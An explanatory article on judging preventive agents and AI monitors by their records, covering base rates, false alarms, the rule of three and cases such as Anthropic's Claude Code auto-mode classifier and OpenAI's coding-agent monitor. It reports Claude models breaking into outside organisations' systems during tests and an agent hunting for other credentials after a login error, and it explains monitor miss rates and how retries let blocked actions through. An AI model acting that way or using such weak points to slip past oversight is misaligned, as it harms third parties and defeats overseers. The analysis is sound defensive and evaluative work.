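# Rewarding preventive roles, where success is the absence of an event

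## What is a preventive role, and why is its success hard to see?

A preventive role is a job whose purpose is to stop some unwanted event. Lifeguards, night watchmen and airport screeners have such jobs, and increasingly so do AI systems. The term *preventive agent* covers any person or AI system in such a role. A record of few or no incidents can come from a guard who does the job well, or from an idle or incompetent one in a place that nobody attacks. This makes it hard to decide whom to keep, what to pay and, where the guard is an AI system, which behaviour to reinforce in training.

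A company that lets an AI model write and run code on its own may use another program to monitor it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one it uses in its own tests in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Similarly, a network defender, who may be an analyst or software acting for one, monitors an organisation's logins and traffic for signs of intrusion and shuts intruders out. A chatbot filter checks users' questions and the chatbot's answers, and withholds dangerous material such as help with making chemical weapons. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a low-compute check on the model's internal activity screens every exchange,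 and a more powerful classifier then assesses the suspicious ones.

A *monitor* is a preventive agent that reviews what others do and raises an alarm or blocks an action. Monitors of AI agents are one tool of *AI control*, the field that designs safety measures "robust to intentional subversion by AI systems" (UK AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends Report*).

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

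Each action a monitor reads is either an attack or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or lets it pass. "Attack" here includes harmful actions by AI agents as well as break-ins by people. The table gives invented counts for a monitor that reads 10,000 actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 80 caught attacks | 20 missed attacks | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 false alarms | 9,801 correct silences | 9,900 |
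| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are real attacks, here 1 per cent. The *detection rate*, also called recall or hit rate, is the share of real attacks that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, which leaves a miss rate of 20 per cent. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1 per cent. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 80 of 179, or about 45 per cent. People often confuse it with the detection rate. Although the monitor catches 80 per cent of attacks, more than half of its alarms are false because harmless cases outnumber attacks by 99 to 1.

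Many monitors score how suspicious each case is and flag those that score above a *threshold*. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. For example, a miss might let someone steal a customer database, while a false alarm might waste an hour of an analyst's time. A monitor over-flags when its threshold is lower than those harms justify, and under-flags when it is higher.

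Filling in the table requires knowing which cases were attacks, and in live use nobody knows this for the unflagged ones. The 20 misses look just like the 9,801 correct silences. Live figures for chatbot filters therefore tend to cover false alarms but not misses. In one month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's newer filter refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. Ordinary traffic is enough to estimate that rate because nearly all of it is harmless, but it isn't enough to estimate the detection rate, because missed attacks aren't flagged. To learn about misses, Anthropic had people attack the system on purpose, and they found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours.

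### Four reasons why nothing happened

Suppose a monitor has watched a company's AI agents for three months and nobody has reported any harm. This could have come about in four quite different ways.

If nobody tried anything, the record gives no information about the monitor's skill, because a program that approved every action without reading it would have the same record. The monitor has then earned neither praise nor blame, and an employer who wants to know how good it is needs other evidence, such as its test results.

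Another possibility is that someone considered an attack and gave up because of the monitor. Deterrence is the best available result, since it avoids both the damage and the clean-up, and the monitor deserves credit for it. But it depends on what the attacker believes about the monitor, and a dummy camera can produce the same belief until people learn that it is fake. A deterred attack also never becomes a case, so it affects the table only by lowering the base rate.

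The monitor may also have stopped an attack. This is the clearest case for credit, and a log entry usually supports it. The amount of credit depends on whether the event was really an attack and, if so, what it would have done.

Finally, an attack may have succeeded without anyone noticing. In that case the monitor failed and needs retraining or replacement, unless no reasonable defender could have caught the attack. A rule that rewards the monitor whenever no harm comes to light would still give it the full reward, as in the other three cases.

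A break-in can succeed without the target noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest break-in dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a disclosure by OpenAI about its own models prompted it to search its records. Two of the organisations had detected nothing by the time Anthropic reached them, and it was still trying to contact the third. Until then, the security teams at those two had the same clean record, with respect to these intrusions, as teams that nobody had attacked.

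In August, Anthropic came across a batch of transcripts that it had overlooked in the search. They included a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

One of the July cases also shows that the same incident can count as caught for one defender and missed for another. A Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry where programmers publish Python software. The registry's own security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, which PyPI's defenders could fairly record as a catch. By then, however, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, and the model had used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

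### Rare events and a missing comparison

Preventive agents are hard to judge for two main reasons. One is that the events they are meant to prevent are rare. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six of them, about one run in 23,500, and these were runs in which the models had been told to attack something. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million varied transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and it found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

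OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents is a similar case. According to IT Brief UK, it had covered tens of millions of agent sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing it. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. This could mean that the models do not scheme or that the monitor cannot recognise scheming. As a partial check, OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. That is reassuring about behaviour people can spot, but it provides little evidence about behaviour that both the employees and the monitor missed.

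Real attacks are rare, so an employer who waits for them to judge whether a monitor is any good may wait a very long time. For the same reason, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms.

The other difficulty is that nobody observes what would have happened without the agent. Gibbons (2026), in *The crash that didn't happen*, recalls a colleague asking at a planning meeting how the monitoring software had benefited the company over the past quarter. The team had put three weeks of engineering time into it, and there had been no incidents. Gibbons had seen the alarms fire and fixed faults before they spread, but still had no good answer.

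Let *L*₁ be the harm that occurred over the quarter with monitoring in place, and *L*₀ the harm that would have occurred without it. The benefit of the monitoring is *L*₀ − *L*₁. The company's records contain *L*₁ but can never contain *L*₀, because the quarter happened only once. If *L*₁ is zero, the benefit is *L*₀, which could be anything from nothing to the loss of the business. Statisticians call the inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical researchers work around it by randomly assigning a treatment across many patients and comparing the groups, which gives the average benefit but not the benefit to any one patient. As Gibbons points out, nobody runs such a trial on engineering teams, and the usual substitutes, such as comparing a team before and after it adopts monitoring, are weaker.

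Gibbons would now answer that there were eleven alarms in the quarter, eight dealt with before users noticed and three that affected users briefly. This count shows how often trouble arises and what it takes to handle. It does not show the value of preventing the other eight from affecting users, and the best available estimate of that is a wide range based on the harm the three caused. This approach seems right for faulty software. The count is a poorer guide to intelligent attackers, because it leaves out those who were deterred and those who got through undetected.

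### Prevention goes unrewarded

If employers cannot see the benefit of prevention, they will probably reward it badly, and there is some evidence that they do. The best-known statement of this point is *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001). The title quotes an engineer at a car company who spoke to them. Repenning and Sterman did more than a dozen detailed case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to find out why programmes for improving how a firm works so often fail.

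Their explanation is that the harm from neglecting upkeep is delayed. A firm's output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of its processes, which includes the state of the machines and the skill of the staff. Capability decays unless people spend time on upkeep. When managers press for more output, workers skip maintenance and training to free up hours. Output rises at once, but capability takes months or longer to fall, so for a while the neglect looks like a success. In one example, managers demand the equivalent of six more hours of work a week from each person. Workers find two by cutting breaks and four by cutting improvement work. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output, conclude that their staff had been slacking, and think the pressure was three times as effective as it was.

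When the neglected process later breaks down, someone has to rescue it, and everyone can see the rescue. Repenning and Sterman found that firms promote the people who save troubled projects at the last minute. These "war heroes" come to fill the senior posts and favor others like themselves. One project leader told them he had risen this way. Their account is persuasive, but the evidence about promotion is mostly what people in these firms said about their own employers.

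Elections offer harder numbers. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief and for spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They used results by county for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and estimated, in essence, this equation:

incumbent party's vote share = county effect + year effect + *β*₁ damage + *β*₂ relief + *β*₃ preparedness + *β*₄ previous vote share

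The regression measures damage and the two kinds of spending as logarithms of dollars per person over the three years before the election. County and year effects control for anything constant about a county and anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The estimates therefore show whether a county voted more heavily for the incumbent party when it had received more money than usual.

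Relief spending was associated with a higher vote share for the incumbent president's party. The coefficient was 0.454 (standard error 0.133), so raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a head went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points. The coefficient for preparedness spending was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness averted about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error is wide, but even the low end of the single-cycle estimate is above a dollar. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

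It is less clear that invisibility explains the result. Healy and Malhotra suggest, as one of several possible causes, that voters cannot see how bad the flood would have been without the levee, but they had no direct test of this. They did find that only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, won none, although anyone can see a cleared street. Part of the pattern may therefore be that people like to receive money. Almost no preparedness spending goes to individuals, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

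Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent would do the reverse. Respondents also preferred hypothetical governors who had spent on prevention, and real ballot measures to fund it passed about as often as other measures. The sample was not random, and people give up nothing by favouring prevention in a survey. Still, the results are compatible with those of Healy and Malhotra, who measured votes rather than opinions. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it, but that they mostly hear about relief because it follows a disaster already in the news.

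If that is correct, the problem is more what the people giving the rewards can see than what they want, and publicity should help. A little evidence suggests it does. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and deliberately involved local businesses and leaders. The change in the incumbent Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to them in the counties involved than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed from the rest in other ways.

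## Why are most alarms false when attacks are rare?

A monitor that seldom makes mistakes can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a medical test gives the right answer for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy ones, and that one person in 10,000 has the disease. If a million people take the test, 100 of them are sick, and 99 of those test positive. But 1 per cent of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

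*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this example to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson published a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in 2000.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Let *p* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Of *N* cases, *Np* are attacks, and the monitor flags *Npd* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are harmless, and the monitor flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

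precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule. It is often easier to work with odds, meaning the number of true alarms for each false one:

true alarms / false alarms = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/*f*

The first factor is the odds, before the monitor examines a case, that it is an attack. The second, *d*/*f*, is the *likelihood ratio* of an alarm, which is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag an attack than a harmless case. The invented monitor in the previous section had a likelihood ratio of 80 and a base rate of 1 per cent, so the odds that an alarm was a real attack were 80 to 99, a precision of 45 per cent. If attacks became 100 times rarer, the same monitor's precision would fall below 1 per cent.

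### A million records a day

Axelsson imagined a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log entries, or audit records, a day. One or two people a day try to break in, and each attempt leaves about ten records. With two attempts, 20 records in a million come from intrusions, so *p* is 0.00002.

Suppose a monitor checks a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If it flags all 20 and only one in 100,000 of the 999,980 harmless records, it raises about ten false alarms a day, so a third of its alarms are false. A more realistic monitor might flag 90 per cent of the intrusion records and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would raise 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day.

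| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |

The detection rate makes little difference to precision. It cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a monitor that already catches 70 per cent of attacks can improve the odds that an alarm is real by a factor of at most about 1.4 by catching the rest. The false-positive rate can fall by a factor of ten or a thousand, which improves those odds by the same factor. For half of all alarms to be real, *f* must be about as small as *pd*. In Axelsson's office, that means flagging no more than about one harmless record in 50,000.

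Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits how useful an intrusion detector can be, and called for fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 events. Several detectors tested in the 1990s had rates ten to a thousand times higher. The best detectors that matched known attack patterns came close to the target, but their tests were artificial and may have made them look better than they were.

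Missed attacks still do harm, but their rarity makes them easy to overlook. In Axelsson's office, 99.998 per cent of records are harmless, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct for that share of records while missing every attack.

### How far the assumptions hold

Axelsson admitted that the base rate was a guess. It also matters that, in the example, a single officer handles the alarms, each record counts as a separate case, and the attack rate stays the same from day to day.

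The officer has other duties and, Axelsson believed, would soon learn to ignore the alarms if half of them were false. Axelsson based this estimate on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, because there were no experiments on this in computer security. It may be too pessimistic, since many analysts today work through alarms that are mostly false, though they sometimes ignore a real one. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) gives the example of the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool had spotted the malware, and a team in Bangalore had passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

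An employer can also hire more officers to check alarms. It may therefore be better to judge a monitor by how many attacks it finds while raising no more false alarms than the staff have time to check.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested attack detection in a simulation of a large technology company's network. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73 per cent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When the analysts could handle only 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1 per cent of the attacks.

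Counting each record separately is more doubtful. An intruder leaves several traces, and a monitor needs to detect only one. If it had a 20 per cent chance of flagging each of ten records, independently of the others, it would flag at least one in 89 per cent of intrusions. In practice the chances are not independent, because a monitor that does not recognise a technique will probably miss all ten records. False alarms also cluster. A nightly backup may set off the same alarm every time, and an analyst who has understood it once can dismiss the rest in seconds.

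The choice of unit also changes the number of false alarms. Axelsson sometimes grouped ten records into one event, which gives 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. The base rate is still 0.00002, so precision stays the same, but a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent produces 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is per record, per event or per session.

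Repeated alarms about the same user can help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for a calculated time before acting on a signal. If a monitor has a 90 per cent detection rate and a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, one alarm raises the odds of an intrusion from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 56. A second, independent alarm would raise them to about 16 to 1 in favour. But waiting gives a real intruder more time, and someone whose legitimate work set off the first alarm may well set off the second.

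The base rate also changes over time. If attempts became ten times as common during a campaign against the office, that monitor's precision would rise from under 2 per cent to about 15 per cent. Axelsson expected the base rate to fall in the long run, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably not grow as quickly.

### What security analysts report

Large organisations employ analysts in security operations centres to decide which alarms matter. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The 99 per cent in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate. Estimates varied widely among survey respondents who gave figures. One reported a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated,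 and another reported 50 in every 200.

The interviewees attributed most of these alarms to what one of them called benign triggers. In these cases, the tool correctly matches a suspicious pattern, but the activity has an innocent explanation. One customer sold an item called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. Such alarms still count as false, but many analysts do not blame the tool for them. Some analysts also pass doubtful alarms on to customers because they are afraid of what will happen if they don't.

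Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, offer measurements instead of impressions. They studied 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Its nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. For the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards, the researchers and the centre's analysts tried to establish the causes:

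| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Outside firms testing the centre's defences at its request caused about 2.7 million of the benign triggers. The precision of the same alarms is at least 27 per cent if failed attacks count as attacks, and about 0.01 per cent if they don't. The definition also matters for Axelsson's example, because its two intrusions a day are attempts, and most attempts presumably fail.

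Even the 0.01 per cent overstates the evidence, because alerts are not independent records. That figure represents 1,114 alerts from only three attacks, and one attack produced 1,101 of them. In that attack, an intruder entered through a misconfigured database and used the machine to try logging in elsewhere, which set off more than a thousand nearly identical alerts.

The centre's data also suggest a limit to Axelsson's conclusion. The network monitor missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and those four came to light through users or other channels. Fewer false alarms might have given the analysts more time, but the monitor would still have missed those attacks.

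Analysts are better at judging whether an alarm is true or false than at explaining what caused it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European centre six cases built from its own alarms. The analysts' judgements were correct 83 per cent of the time, but only 39 per cent of their explanations identified the actual cause. The sample is small, and the researchers do not generalise from it. Still, where most alarms are harmless, an analyst can easily be right about one without understanding it.

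### AI as a second reader

Reading alarms is an obvious job for AI. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 responses, 79 per cent of security operations centres used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent had built them into a defined workflow.

A model that reads one alarm at a time may lack the local base rate. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for a university's security centre and studied 108 cases in which analysts used it. The assistant labelled 40 cases uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of alert, about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. These connections look suspicious in isolation, but the analysts knew that students there set them up all the time. Banstola and colleagues attribute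 the assistant's uncertainty to "a missing prior, not a reasoning failure". The analysts had seen the assistant's output before they decided, so their verdicts are not an independent check on it.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. One complained that a model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft. But as practitioners hand over more of the reading to AI, they worry less about false alarms and more about attacks that nobody notices because everyone relied on the model.

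Canale's simulation supports that worry. A language model removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms it read, but it also dismissed between 31 and 44 per cent of the attacks. It therefore kept 56 to 69 per cent of attacks and about 10 per cent of false alarms, a likelihood ratio of about 6. Precision improves a good deal, but counting only the remaining false alarms would leave out the attacks the model dismissed.

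*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when AI agents could search the logs themselves. It tested five common designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. Every design missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts, partly because the agents tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that there was no attack, when they might have searched in the wrong place.

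The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The system missed only 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts. These rates imply about a dozen false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts, and a precision of about 95 per cent.

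These figures are impressive, but 18 per cent of the alerts in the test came from an attack. If only one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, the same error rates would give a precision below 1 per cent. The test may also have been easy, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it makes the result a weak guide to other attacks.

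*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports 98 per cent accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5 on 100 alerts. The model caught 48 of the 50 real attacks and correctly dismissed all 50 false alarms. A system with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would still have about a 60 per cent chance of dismissing all 50. In Axelsson's office, such a system would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

### Two-stage screening

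Screening cases in two stages can reduce false alarms. Anthropic does this in its chatbot filter and in Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93 per cent of these requests, and after a while some stop reading them, much as Axelsson feared the officer would.

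Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier that can approve an agent's actions instead of the user. It is mainly meant to catch honest mistakes and "overeager" actions, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one real case, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials.

Low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the classifier. For the rest, the first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real overeager actions. The first stage alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5 per cent and missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions. With both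 stages, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4 per cent and the miss rate rose to 17 per cent.

The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the rates multiply:

*d* = *d*₁ × *d*₂ and *f* = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Here *d*₂ and *f*₂ are the second stage's rates among the actions the first stage flagged. The first stage flags 93.4 per cent of overeager actions and 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 11. The second stage keeps 89 per cent (83/93.4) of the overeager actions that reach it and 4.7 per cent (0.4/8.5) of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 19. The ratio for the whole system is 83/0.4, or about 208.

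Testing each stage separately on all traffic and multiplying the results is valid only if the stages' errors are independent. They probably are not, since the same model processes the same material twice.

Now assume that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Nobody knows the true figure, but this one shows what the two stages do to a million actions:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
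| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 208 |
| Dangerous actions flagged, out of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions flagged, out of 999,900 | about 85,000 | about 4,000 |
| Precision | 0.11% | 2.0% |

The second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms and lets through ten more dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real.

The miss rate is the less certain of the two measurements because it is based on only 52 actions. The classifier missed about nine of them, or 17 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the sample also leaves out any that nobody noticed. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier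 had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

### When false alarms are cheap

A precision of 2 per cent means about 48 false alarms for each true one. That many false alarms are tolerable in Claude Code because each usually leads to only one retry. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so the user doesn't have to be involved.

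Blocking is worthwhile if a dangerous action does more than 48 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm means a 30-second retry, blocking breaks even when the damage it prevents would take 24 minutes to repair, and repairing a production database could easily take longer. If an analyst had to spend half an hour on each false alarm, the 4,000 in the table would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. That is 24 hours for each dangerous action caught, which might be reasonable to prevent the theft of a customer database but not the deletion of a minor file.

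Retries also give a dangerous agent more chances. With a miss rate of 17 per cent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent. Similar attempts will tend to get the same verdict, so the real figure is probably lower. Anthropic limits the risk by stopping the agent after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and asking the user what to do. If no user is present, the session ends. The limit can also interrupt a harmless agent, which would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 screened actions at a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent.

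## How much does a record without incidents prove?

A clean record is evidence that incidents are not very common. How uncommon they must be depends on the length of the record and on whether anyone would have noticed an incident.

Let *p* be the chance of an incident in one trial, where a trial may be a surgical operation, a mile of driving or a session of an AI agent. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This shrinks as *p* grows. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

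(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be confident only that the death rate is below about 3/100, or 3 per cent. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

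*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule of three to published reports on keyhole surgery. None of the reports mentioned a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the report.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that treating this upper bound as an estimate can distort comparisons. For example, one monitor might catch all 100 attacks in a test while another misses two. The rule of three gives the first a miss rate of up to 3 per cent, and the second has an observed miss rate of 2 per cent. Anyone who compared those figures would choose the monitor that did worse. Comparing upper bounds avoids this, because the second monitor's is about 6 per cent.

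Bayesian statisticians estimate the rate by starting with a prior (a view of how likely each rate is before seeing the record) and updating it. When the record has no incidents, the estimate depends a good deal on the prior. Two priors that statisticians often treat as neutral, the uniform and the Jeffreys, give average rates of about 1/*n* and 1/(2*n*). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing the prior on existing knowledge and stating that knowledge openly, because deliberately pessimistic figures can lead to bad decisions later.

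### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had travelled about 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015, which was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times the human one.

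That calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. Cars that are safer than human drivers will still kill people occasionally, so the test has to show that they do so less often. If their true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take some 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeated the exercise using Bayesian methods with several priors, and the distances were still prohibitive.

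Crashes of any kind are much easier to study, because 190 were reported per 100 million miles. The fleet could demonstrate that it matches that rate by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month. But a low crash rate does not establish a low death rate, because fatal crashes may have different causes from other crashes.

### Twenty quiet years

An employer usually has the narrower question of whether a particular defender is good. Suppose a good defender has a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year, a poor one has a 10 per cent chance, and the employer initially thinks the two equally likely. A year without a breach has a probability of 0.95 under a good defender and 0.90 under a poor one, so each such year multiplies the odds that the defender is good by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. After *t* years without a breach, the odds are 1.056 to the power *t*, which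 reaches 3 to 1 after about 20 years.

| Quiet years | Odds that the defender is good | Chance of this record if good | Chance of this record if poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 to 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 1.3 to 1 | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 1.7 to 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 2.9 to 1 | 36% | 12% |

Even after 20 years without a breach, there is a one in four chance that the defender is poor. It would take more than 54 years to be 95 per cent certain that the defender is good. An employer who insisted on a 20-year record without a breach would also reject nearly two thirds of good defenders, since only 36 per cent of them would achieve one.

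A breach is stronger evidence than a quiet year. It is twice as likely with the poor defender as with the good one, so it halves the odds that the defender is good and cancels the evidence from about 13 quiet years. But one breach still leaves much doubt, and an employer who fires defenders after their first breach will often fire good ones.

AI defenders have an advantage here, because one model can work at many companies at once. If it protected 100 companies for a year and five had breaches, the record would favour the good design over the poor one by about 5 to 1. This assumes the companies' risks are independent, which they may not be, since an attacker who finds a weakness in the model can use it against all of them.

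The figures also hold only if every breach is discovered. If half go unnoticed under either defender, it takes about 42 years without a recorded breach to reach 3-to-1 odds in favour of the good defender. The problem is worse if the poor defender also notices fewer breaches. Suppose the good defender discovers every breach and the poor one only four in ten. The chance of a recorded breach each year is then 5 per cent under the good defender and 4 per cent under the poor one, so a clean record is slight evidence that the defender is the poor one, unless the employer has an independent way of finding breaches.

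### Allowing for missed events

The rule of three needs only a small change to allow for missed events. If *p* is the base rate and *d* the monitor's detection rate, each case has a chance *pd* of producing a true alarm. A record of *n* cases without a true alarm puts an upper bound of 3/*n* on *pd*, and so

*p* ≤ 3/(*nd*)

If *d* is unknown and might be close to zero, there is no useful bound on *p*.

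Veterinary surveys can also find no cases of a disease that is present. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* examined scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, in 20 European countries and found an average prevalence of 0.65 per 1,000 for the atypical form. In a country with that prevalence, 4,092 perfect tests would have a 7 per cent chance of finding no cases. If the tests missed half of the infected animals, the chance would be 26 per cent.

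Nigeria went 23 months from July 2014 without detecting wild poliovirus. The virus can spread unnoticed because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and sewage testing covers only some places. In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each district's clinics and sewage tests would have been to find the virus if it was there, and calculated an 85 per cent probability that it had gone. But it was still circulating, and it reappeared in the north-east in July 2016. One case does not refute the estimate, which left a 15 per cent chance of this happening. By August 2020, when Nigeria's elimination became official, the same model gave a 98 per cent probability that the virus had gone.

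### OpenAI's internal monitor

The same formula applies to OpenAI's March 2026 report on the monitor for its internal coding agents, which had read tens of millions of sessions without putting a real one at the highest severity. Taking 30 million sessions as an example, the bound depends on how often the monitor would recognise behaviour of the highest severity, such as scheming:

| Detection rate for such behaviour | Upper bound on its frequency | Sessions that could have gone unnoticed |
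|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 0 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | about 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | about 300 |
| 0% | none | any number |

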